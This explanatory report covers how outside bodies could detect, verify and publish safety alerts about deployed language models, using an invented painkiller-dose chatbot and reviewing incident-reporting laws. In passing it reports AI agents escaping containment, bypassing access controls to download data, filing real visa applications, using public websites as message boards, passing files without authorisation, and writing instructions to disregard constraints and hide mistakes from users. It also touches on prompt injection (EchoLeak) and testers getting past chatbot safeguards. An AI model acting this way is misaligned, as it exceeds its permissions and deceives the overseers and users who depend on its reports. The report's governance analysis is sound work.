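# Safety Alerts for Language Models: How Outsiders Can Find, Check and Publicise Failures in Deployed AI Systems

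## What a safety alert about a language model is

A safety alert is a public warning that a product already in use can fail in a harmful way. It names the product and gives advice on what to do. Aviation authorities, medicines regulators and software security teams routinely issue such warnings. Alerts about large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are newer and are published in many different places. The public often depends on the company that built a model to disclose its failures.

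That dependence can delay warnings. In 2026 OpenAI and other AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents (models that act on computers as well as write text) broke out of the environments meant to contain them, according to a Reuters report that the broadcaster CNA carried in November. According to the report, the companies often disclosed these incidents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out. A third party, meaning anyone who neither developed nor deployed the system, such as a researcher, a user group or an independent institute, could issue its own warnings. It would first need terms precise enough to distinguish a warning from the many things that resemble one.

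### From flaw to incident

In an invented example, a company trains a language model and offers it to the public as a chatbot. The company is both the developer, which trains the model, and a deployer, which builds the model into something people use. A pharmacy chain that uses the same model in its app's help assistant is a second deployer. After the developer updates the model, the chatbot sometimes gives too high an answer when people ask how many tablets of a common painkiller they can safely take in a day. The limit on the packet is eight, but in about one in fifty of these conversations the chatbot's answer is twelve.

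The setting, at least, is realistic. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says that healthcare organisations have been fairly cautious about adopting AI, so consumers use general-purpose systems as health tools by default.

The chatbot's tendency to answer "twelve" is a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common form for reporting AI failures, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can exist before anyone is harmed. The tendency is also a hazard, the safety engineer's word for conditions that may lead to an incident. Security specialists say "vulnerability", which *FLARE-AI* gives the same core definition as "flaw". The choice between those two words depends mostly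 on the speaker's profession, though "vulnerability" fits best where there is an attacker. If someone could make the chatbot raise the dose by planting hidden text on a web page, that would be a vulnerability, whereas the faulty update does its damage without an attacker.

A flaw in a model can cause harm only once someone encounters it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call this middle link a "situation", meaning that the hazard now has contact with the outside world. Suppose a man with toothache asks a model how many of his tablets he can take a day, and it answers twelve. If he checks the packet and takes eight instead, the event is a near miss, because it could have caused harm but did not. If a woman gets the same answer, takes twelve tablets a day for a week and ends up in hospital, the event is an incident, a real event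 in which an AI system contributed to harm, loss or a policy violation.

Because of the last two words of that definition, a case can be both an incident and a near miss. If the developer's own policy forbids false medical advice, the man's conversation broke that policy and counts as an incident under *FLARE-AI*'s wording, even though he is fine. The near-miss label is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to warn the public, because it records that the failure reached a person and that only his habit of reading packets kept him from harm.

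Organisations differ on whether potential harm counts as an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many regulators borrow, reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard", as its article *Name it to tame it* explains. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act's term "serious incident" also excludes near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, includes them. For example, it lists Uber's autonomous cars running red lights as an incident because of the "near harm" involved, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The man with toothache would therefore appear in one collection but not another, and their totals would not be comparable.

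Incidents are even harder to count when the same failure repeats. If three hundred people get the answer twelve and act on it, that could be one incident or three hundred. Sidhu and colleagues list this question among their open problems. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) offers a partial answer by classing an event as a "variant" of a known incident if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same system. An alert can avoid some of this difficulty because its subject is the flaw. The woman's stay in hospital is important evidence, but other users need to know that the chatbot is still giving out the wrong number.

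### Reports and alerts

Wei and Heim reviewed the literature on AI governance and found that writers use "reporting", "sharing" and "disclosure" interchangeably. They define a reporting system more narrowly, as a formal channel that carries information one way, from someone who knows about an incident to an institution responsible for oversight. If the woman's doctor fills in a form for a regulator, the doctor has made an incident report. A safety alert instead goes to the people at risk. It would tell users of the chatbot that the doses it gives for this painkiller may be too high, and that they should follow the dose on the packet or ask a pharmacist.

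An alert needs stronger proof than a user's report. A user can send in a single puzzling screenshot, and a good reporting channel should take it, since the recipient can investigate. The writer of an alert can't rely on someone else to investigate before the public sees it. A false alarm may scare people away from a product that works, and several may lead them to ignore the next warning.

They also call for different details. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, how the user reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, which matters for local law. A person with a headache needs to know the name of the product and the right number of tablets.

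A report doesn't automatically become an alert, either. Under the EU AI Act, companies' reports of serious incidents go to different parts of the EU system, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody there has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public. They add that the reporting laws in California and New York don't require public disclosure either. So a prompt and accurate report could sit in an official's files while the chatbot went on answering "twelve". The AI Incident Database comes closer to a warning, since anyone can read it, but after reading what happened to one user, the next user still has to work out what to do.

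### Why language models are hard to warn about

A safety alert about a language model cannot give readers a check as definite as matching a car part against the part number in a recall notice.

One reason is that the same input can give different outputs. A chatbot normally draws each piece of its reply at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can produce the answer "eight tablets" on Monday and "twelve tablets" on Tuesday. If the wrong answer appears one time in fifty, a tester who asks twenty times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). The tester could honestly conclude that the woman had misremembered. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel therefore want reports about a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts.

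Official testers face the same difficulty. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, covertly tested whether four widely used chatbots would supply information useful for an attack. All four did after investigators got round the safeguards. The GAO accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results could not be used to compare the platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The tests showed that the failure was possible, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

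A low failure rate can still produce many wrong answers. If a hundred thousand people a day ask the invented chatbot about this painkiller and it answers one in fifty of them wrongly, it gives two thousand wrong answers a day. The hundred thousand is the exposure, the number of people or conversations that the failure could have affected. Complaints are very hard to interpret without this number. Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report, how widely they use the system and how often each use does harm.

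Models also change, often without visible notice to users. After the GAO published its findings in November, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the testing had taken place months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since made considerable safety improvements, as Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reported. That may well be true, but only repeating the tests on the newer models could check it. Without those tests, readers could not tell which findings still applied to the chatbot they were using.

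The painkiller flaw could likewise disappear in Thursday's update and return in another a month later. An alert therefore needs a date and, if anyone can find it out, the model's version. The version is often missing from the start. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that most collect only the model's name or leave further details to a free-text box.

The writer of an alert must also decide which products to name. Companies build general-purpose models into prominent products, often without the public's knowledge, and Longpre and Appel point out that this makes it difficult even to list everyone who should hear about a flaw. The pharmacy's customers may not know whose model is answering them, so an alert that names only the chatbot will miss them. But one that names the model and everything built on it may be wrong about the pharmacy, which could have set up its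 assistant to take doses from the official leaflet and so never show the wrong number. Someone has to test both the chatbot and the pharmacy's assistant. Some flaws also appear in several developers' models, so other companies' products may need testing too.

### Failures in use and failures in testing

Much of what OpenAI disclosed in 2026 did not involve customers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), an unreleased research model inserted stray instructions, including some to disregard its normal constraints, into the summaries it used to continue its own work, and OpenAI identified 27 such summaries.

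Writers disagree about whether events like these belong in the same category as the painkiller case. Wei and Heim define an incident so that it can happen at any stage of a model's life because, they argue, not all incidents happen after release. Other writers restrict the word to systems in use. An OpenAI spokesperson said in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) across training, evaluation and deployment.

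Mixing the stages can produce alarming numbers that are of little use to members of the public deciding whether to trust a chatbot about tablets. In September 2026 the news site Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. As Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* explains, the total includes incidents from both internal testing and real-world environments, and some come from exercises in which the companies deliberately try to make a model misbehave. With hundreds of thousands of runs, even a small failure rate can produce such a total.

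A safety alert concerns a deployed system. If the wrong dose had appeared only in a test build, the developer would have had a bug to fix but no users to warn. A failure in training can still be relevant to a product that people later use. IT-Online reported that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, from the model family that preceded its current flagship, many instances of the model wrote instructions into their working summaries to conceal mistakes from the user. Users would reasonably want to know whether any of that behaviour survived into the released version, which they can't tell from the training record alone.

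Outsiders mainly see failures of deployed products, because anyone can open a chatbot and type. Training runs and internal tests take place on the developer's machines, and the logs stay there. Occasionally, traces of this activity appear elsewhere. According to ITPro's summary of a Reuters report, six independent investigators found that OpenAI's agents had used ten further websites as message boards during an evaluation, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site. The investigators could read what the agents had left on those pages, but they could not examine the evaluation itself. A third-party alert service should expect most of its work to resemble the painkiller case and to depend on developers for the rest.

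### From first report to follow-up

For the painkiller flaw, the work would go roughly as follows. The outside body finds out which products use the model, in which version, and how many people ask them about doses. It collects reports and does triage, sorting them by seriousness, credibility and urgency. It also watches for a signal, which is a pattern that suggests a common cause and justifies investigation but isn't proof. Rather than wait for complaints, it asks the chatbot dosing questions too. Once it has checked that the failure is real and measured how often it happens, it will usually turn to coordinated disclosure, telling the developer privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. Ideally it does all this under a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects people who test and report in good faith from penalties. Then it decides how strong the warning should be, writes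 it, and gets it to the people who use the chatbot and the pharmacy's app. Some weeks later, it checks whether they noticed the warning and whether the answer is eight again.

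## The information an alert needs and who holds it

To justify a warning about the painkiller answers, the outside body needs to know what happened; which model, version and product gave the answers; what conditions cause the failure; how often it occurs; how many people it could reach; how bad the harm is; and what users can do about it. No single party has all of this information. The woman who went to hospital has her conversation and the developer has the version number, but the failure rate may be unknown until someone tests for it.

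The table lists who usually holds each item and what a third party can use instead if the holder refuses to share it. A hosting platform is a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them.

| What the alert needs | Who usually holds it | What a third party can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The user; the developer and deployer, if they keep logs | The user's own copy of the conversation |
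| Model, version and product | The developer; the deployer or hosting platform for its own service | Product name, date, time, settings and route of access |
| Conditions | The user (what she typed); the developer and deployer (hidden instructions and settings) | Tests that change one detail at a time |
| How often it fails | Often nobody, until someone tests | Repeated tests through the same product |
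| Exposure | The developer, deployers and hosting platforms, each for its own part; nobody for copies that people run privately | A range built from public user numbers and surveys |
| How bad the harm is | Doctors and pharmacists; the user, for her own case | Published medical guidance and an expert's opinion |
| What users can do | Pharmacists and regulators; the developer, for any fix | Advice that holds whatever the chatbot answers |

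An alert can go out with some of these items only roughly known. It can give a date instead of the version, and a range instead of an exact figure for the exposure. It is much harder to do without the product's name, proof that the failure is real, or something useful for readers to do.

The table omits the cause of the failure because users can protect themselves without knowing it, and finding it can take a long time. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. Users could have been warned about the flattery before anyone had explained it.

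### The painkiller case, item by item

The woman should submit her whole conversation as evidence, because something she typed earlier may have affected the answer. If the product gives each conversation an identifier, she should include that too. The developer can use it to find the conversation in its logs, which the outside body can't open. Ezell and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, whose users can include a conversation ID with a complaint so that the company can find the matching records.

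The version is harder to establish. Some developers told Longpre and colleagues that a name such as "Claude" is not specific enough. It covers several model families and versions, modes such as extended thinking (in which the model reasons for longer before answering), and several routes of access, from Claude's own website to products such as the code editor Cursor. Three versions, two modes and three routes would make eighteen combinations, and the painkiller flaw might occur in only one.

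Even knowing the exact version of a model isn't enough to tell how a product behaves, because developers usually place hidden instructions, called the system prompt, in front of every conversation on their own websites. In May 2025 someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The same model might have run without those instructions when used through its programming interface (API), since Ezell and colleagues point out that an API may have no system prompt at all. The outside body should therefore put its dosing questions to the chatbot on the website where the woman asked hers, rather than through the API.

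Published accounts of incidents seldom give the exact model and version. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security counted 59 incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, which companies could normally look up in their own records. Manifold sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and it counted only incidents that became public.

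To find the conditions, testers can vary the question. They might use the brand name and then the generic name, mention toothache or leave it out, and try several languages. Language matters because, as Ezell and colleagues note, models can succeed at a task in English and fail at it in another language. If the answer "twelve" appeared only in Spanish, an alert in English would not reach the people who needed it.

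The developer could search its logs for the failure, but only after someone had told it what to look for. Until then, asking the live chatbot the same question repeatedly is probably the best way to estimate how often the answer is wrong.

Outsiders depend on companies more for information about exposure than for any other item in an alert. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) separates information about where companies have built AI into their services from information about how people use those services. Both matter here. The pharmacy's use of the model is an example of the first kind, and the daily number of dosing questions is an example of the second. According to the paper, governments and the public could see little of how different sectors deploy AI.

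If the developer won't give a figure, the outside body can estimate one. Suppose the company has told investors that the chatbot has 100 million users a day, and a large survey suggests that between one in 2,500 and one in 500 of them ask about this painkiller each day. That gives an exposure of 40,000 to 200,000 people a day. If one answer in fifty is wrong, the chatbot would tell 800 to 4,000 people a day the wrong dose. The range is wide, but even the lower figure is a good reason to warn people.

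The pharmacy's customers are in addition to that. The developer may be able to count the calls that the pharmacy's app makes to its model, but it can't see whether the app corrects the dose before showing it to the customer. Only the pharmacy or a tester who uses the app knows that.

The AI companies have no special knowledge of how severe the harm is. A pharmacist can explain what twelve tablets a day could do to a healthy adult, and whether some people are at greater risk. The woman's hospital record adds one confirmed injury, but it can't show how common such injuries are. Users can follow the instructions on the packet or ask a pharmacist, and that advice will remain sound even if the developer changes the model.

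### Agents leave more to investigate

If the pharmacy turns its assistant into an agent that can look up leaflets, read a customer's order history and reorder tablets, a copy of the chat becomes much weaker evidence. The important events may have happened between the customer's question and the reply.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups: faults in the system's design or training, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in how it handled the task. Investigators often need records that the user never sees to tell these apart. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-support agent normally looks up a person's order history but gives generic advice when a limit on requests prevents the lookup. The pharmacy's agent could fail in the same way if it usually took the dose from the official leaflet but answered from the model alone whenever the leaflet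 service was down. Testers who asked while the service was running would find nothing wrong.

The activity log would show the failed lookup. Ezell and colleagues want such logs to cover every component's inputs and outputs, including the instructions to the model, the web pages or files it received, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each step. The written reasoning needs careful reading because it does not always match the process that produced the model's answer.

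Investigators also need a list of the agent's tools and what each one allowed it to do. In 2024 the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris described an agent that had remote access to his computer and made changes he hadn't asked for, which left it unusable. In a case like the pharmacy's, the list would also help the writer of an alert decide what to recommend. If the agent can place orders without asking, the alert could recommend that customers switch off automatic ordering but still use the agent to check opening hours.

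A third party without the logs can set up a test account, give the agent harmless tasks and record each visible action. This record may be enough to show that the agent orders too many tablets. It won't show what the agent read or tried in the background, so the alert shouldn't include claims about that.

### Tracing an action to an agent and its operator

Agents also act on other people's websites, where the person affected may not know which company's model was involved. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the website's owner sees the requests that arrive, and the company hosting the model sees the calls to it and the account that made them, but neither can match the requests to the calls alone.

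For example, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken in. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had driven the attack, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Chocron and colleagues report that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI only when their investigations met.

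Outside investigators often cannot identify the model behind an incident or its operator, the person or company running the agent. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, reports that the research lab Transluce found crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June 2026. The tactics resembled activity that Transluce had earlier attributed to OpenAI, but Transluce did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. An October entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, about automated searches of historical newspapers, lists both model and operator as unknown. Such findings can support a warning to website owners about a pattern of attack, but an alert that named a product because of similar tactics could easily accuse the wrong company.

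Chocron and colleagues propose using planted text to close the gap. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference code in a support message. The agent passes the phrase to its model with everything else it reads. The body then gives the model's host the phrase and a narrow time window, and the host searches its logs for the matching account. In the paper's tests, this worked almost perfectly when operators weren't trying to hide. For operators who filter or reword incoming text, the researchers instead plant combinations of meaning, such as a particular topic and tone, that the agent needs to do its task.

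The method works only if the agent is still active or a phrase was in place when the agent arrived, so it would have been little help with the Canadian attempts months later. It also fails if the host keeps no logs, and it doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

Another approach is to have agents identify themselves when they act. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for a national identity layer in China, in which an agent can sign its actions with a private cryptographic key. A website that keeps the signed record can prove which agent acted, and a legal process can then link that agent to a person without publishing the name. According to the paper, anything an agent does outside the signed channel still has to be traced by ordinary investigation. An agent that has broken out of a test environment seems especially likely to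 act outside that channel.

### Keeping the records long enough

Developers can delete evidence before anyone knows that it matters. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. A polite conversation containing a wrong dose might well not be flagged as a violation. If the woman took the tablets for a week, spent the next week in hospital and then waited a fortnight for her doctor to report the case, the developer would have only a couple of days left to find and save her conversation.

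The delays for agents can be even longer. In Manifold's count, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Companies may well keep the logs of incidents they are investigating, but by the time an outsider learns from the disclosure that a similar case might exist, its records may already have been deleted.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, which should be longer where mistakes could be severe, and extend it when an investigation needs more time. They also recommend a change log for each new version. For the painkiller flaw, this log could show whether the wrong answers began with a particular update. In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended that policymakers specify what data the developers of the most advanced models must preserve and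 require more reliable attribution of agents.

A duty on developers alone would not cover models that people download and run themselves. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should cover the whole chain of companies involved in deployment, because developers of such models are poorly placed to observe incidents. If the pharmacy ran a downloaded model on its own servers, it might hold the only logs. In the meantime, an alert service can at least preserve its own evidence by saving dated transcripts of every test and same-day copies of the product's public pages.

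### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Privacy is the most serious of the usual objections to sharing these records. The woman's conversation may reveal her illness, her age and her other medicines, and keeping millions of such conversations for longer increases the amount that could leak. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs and anonymous identifiers, but redaction might remove the detail that changed the answer, such as her age or another medicine. Testers can partly avoid the problem by inventing a patient with similar details and asking the question again. The woman can also choose to share her own conversation.

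Some business customers have agreements that the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases, and propose strict limits on who qualifies for such agreements. A hospital might reasonably refuse to give up its agreement, and the outside body would then have to rely on the hospital's own records and on new tests.

The trade-secret objection is weaker against an alert than against a full investigation. Users don't need to see the training data or the system prompt to learn that a dose is wrong. A version number reveals little, and a developer that considers its usage figures sensitive could release a range, such as "50,000 to 200,000 painkiller questions a day". The figure must concern the people at risk, because a total for all the chatbot's users would include millions who never ask it about medicine.

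Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check a repair. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues found that the public advisories left out the details needed to explain why Copilot had followed the hidden instructions. They also found that investigators would need Copilot's logs and a record of the changes to judge whether the fix was adequate.

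A trusted intermediary could examine such material without publishing it. As a precedent for closer access, Ezell and colleagues cite the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. But the public would have to trust the intermediary, and the researchers warn that regulators may lack the necessary expertise. They suggest releasing part of the data, or publishing regular reports on trends, so that private findings still face some outside scrutiny.

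Existing information exchanges between companies are a poor substitute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement focuses narrowly on national security and public safety risks, so it probably wouldn't cover a model giving the wrong dose of a painkiller. Details of how the companies use it are also unclear.

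The security objection to publishing details depends on whether there is an attacker who could use them. Publishing the question that produces "twelve tablets" helps nobody do harm and lets readers check the claim. Publishing the exact wording of a malicious email before a fix would be reckless, although an alert could still warn people not to let the assistant read messages from strangers. Tracing agents is also risky, because someone could use the log search to unmask a person who has done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues therefore require the host to accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and record each one. For a public alert, the host could confirm the model and version and withhold the account holder's name.

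## What developers disclose, by law and by choice

Suppose the chatbot's developer finds the painkiller flaw in its own logs before any outsider does. Neither of the two American state laws on reporting AI incidents would oblige it to tell anyone. EU law might require a report if someone had been seriously harmed, but the report would go to an official, not to the people taking the tablets. A third party that wants to issue alerts needs to know where these duties stop, because beyond them it has to rely on what companies choose to reveal and what it can find for itself.

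### The laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
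- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The painkiller flaw would almost certainly fall outside the law however many people it hurt, because a wrong answer to a medical question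 is none of these things.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definitions in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), match California's almost word for word.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives them 72 hours, starting when they know enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer would find it hard to gain time by prolonging its investigation. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, lists penalties in the New York bill of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

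The EU's threshold is much lower. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*). Serious harm to one person's health is enough, so the case of the woman who took twelve tablets a day might qualify.

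Two EU duties use this definition. The first already applies and covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The second covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2026 the EU postponed the second duty to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act.

The California and New York entries in the table are based on the statutes, and the EU entries are based on Hennis's account. In the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market.

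| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | A yearly anonymised summary, first due 1 January 2027 |
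| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | A yearly anonymised summary from 1 January 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under a code of practice, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | No one has a mandate to publish the reports |
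| EU, high-risk systems (postponed) | Providers; deployers must inform the provider first, then the authority | Serious incident | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | No one has a mandate to publish the reports |

Both states exempt the incident reports from their public-records laws. California's yearly summary goes to the legislature and the governor, and under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) it must contain only "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. A safety alert has to name the product, so this summary can't serve as one. It might still help an alert service see which kinds of failure are becoming more common, if there are enough reports to summarise.

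Developers have to publish more before anything goes wrong. When they release a frontier model in California, they must post a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, the languages it supports and a way for the public to contact them. For the painkiller flaw, the outside body could use the list of languages to plan its tests and the published contact to report the results.

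It could also report to the state, since both laws require a channel through which developers and members of the public can report a critical safety incident. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

### What Washington has demanded

No comparable federal law covers AI incidents. In late September 2026 President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). He also signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies that supports independent auditors and measures against unintended model behaviour. The accord isn't binding, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News.

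The task force took a harder line in October. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, unable to load a practice copy of a US government form, had found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force then told AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and quickly put right any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences. A few days later it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a reporting process for companies. Because the demand came before there was an official way to comply, it is probably better to treat it as political pressure than as a legal duty.

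On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as a significant, "uninstructed" action by an agent that undermines the rules or safeguards its operator has set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

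This definition is far wider than California's because an event can count even if nobody is hurt. It is narrower in another respect, because "uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do. For example, it could be a control incident if the pharmacy's agent ignored a spending limit and ordered a hundred packets of tablets on its own. The agencies would class the same order differently if hidden text on a web page had told the agent to place it, even though the effect on the customer would be the same.

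The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes practices for preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For reporting, companies should meet any existing legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. They should also share details with the public as early as feasible "where appropriate", which leaves that decision to the company.

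A chatbot that gives a wrong dose would usually fall outside this guidance, since it has not broken through any control. NIST may cover such cases later. It plans to revise its main guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

At a White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials urged government agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. The unnamed official who described the meeting to Bloomberg said that the agencies' criteria for taking action might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing information. CNA reported that Michael also described progress on national reporting standards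 at the meeting. An older law that protects companies when they exchange information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

As of early December 2026, the binding duties specific to AI incidents come from California's law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Future federal standards could replace some of the state reporting, because both states allow their offices to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer that took this route would still have to send New York copies of its federal reports. California's law has no such requirement, so its officials could see less than they do now.

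### OpenAI's misalignment reports

OpenAI's disclosure scheme followed an embarrassing Reuters report, which the company confirmed on 5 September 2026, that a swarm of its agents had used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as message boards. Reuters also reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Hennis concludes that the wiki episode meets none of the criteria in the EU's definition of a serious incident, though he notes that this is his own reading and not a regulator's ruling. On that reading, OpenAI could have said nothing about the wiki without breaking the reporting rules.

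Later that month the company published a procedure for such cases, together with six first reports. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes how it works. Any employee can flag a possible incident to the safety and alignment teams. Investigators then establish what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. They assign the case to one of three tracks:

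- "Ready for disclosure" covers incidents that need little further work. OpenAI aims to publish these within six business days.
- "Minor investigation" covers cases that need more technical review first. The target is 12 business days.
- "Larger investigation", or the slow track, covers complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company. It has no fixed timetable.

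The first six reports cover behaviour from the previous six months. Besides the stray instructions in task summaries and the concealed mistakes, they describe models that uploaded files to the internet in order to cite them, and models that passed files to one another without authorisation. OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual incidents and are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. The warning is fair, but it means readers can't use the reports to judge their own risk.

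These target times are good by the standards of 2026, but they suit a record of past failures better than a warning about a current one. The invented chatbot gives 2,000 wrong doses a day. If its developer used the same procedure and put the flaw on the middle track, 12 business days would be at least 16 calendar days, enough time for another 32,000 wrong doses. An incident that has reached another organisation may well be put on the slow track, and the victim would then wait for an investigation with no deadline.

 

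### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

Companies that use agents have proposed their own scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*.

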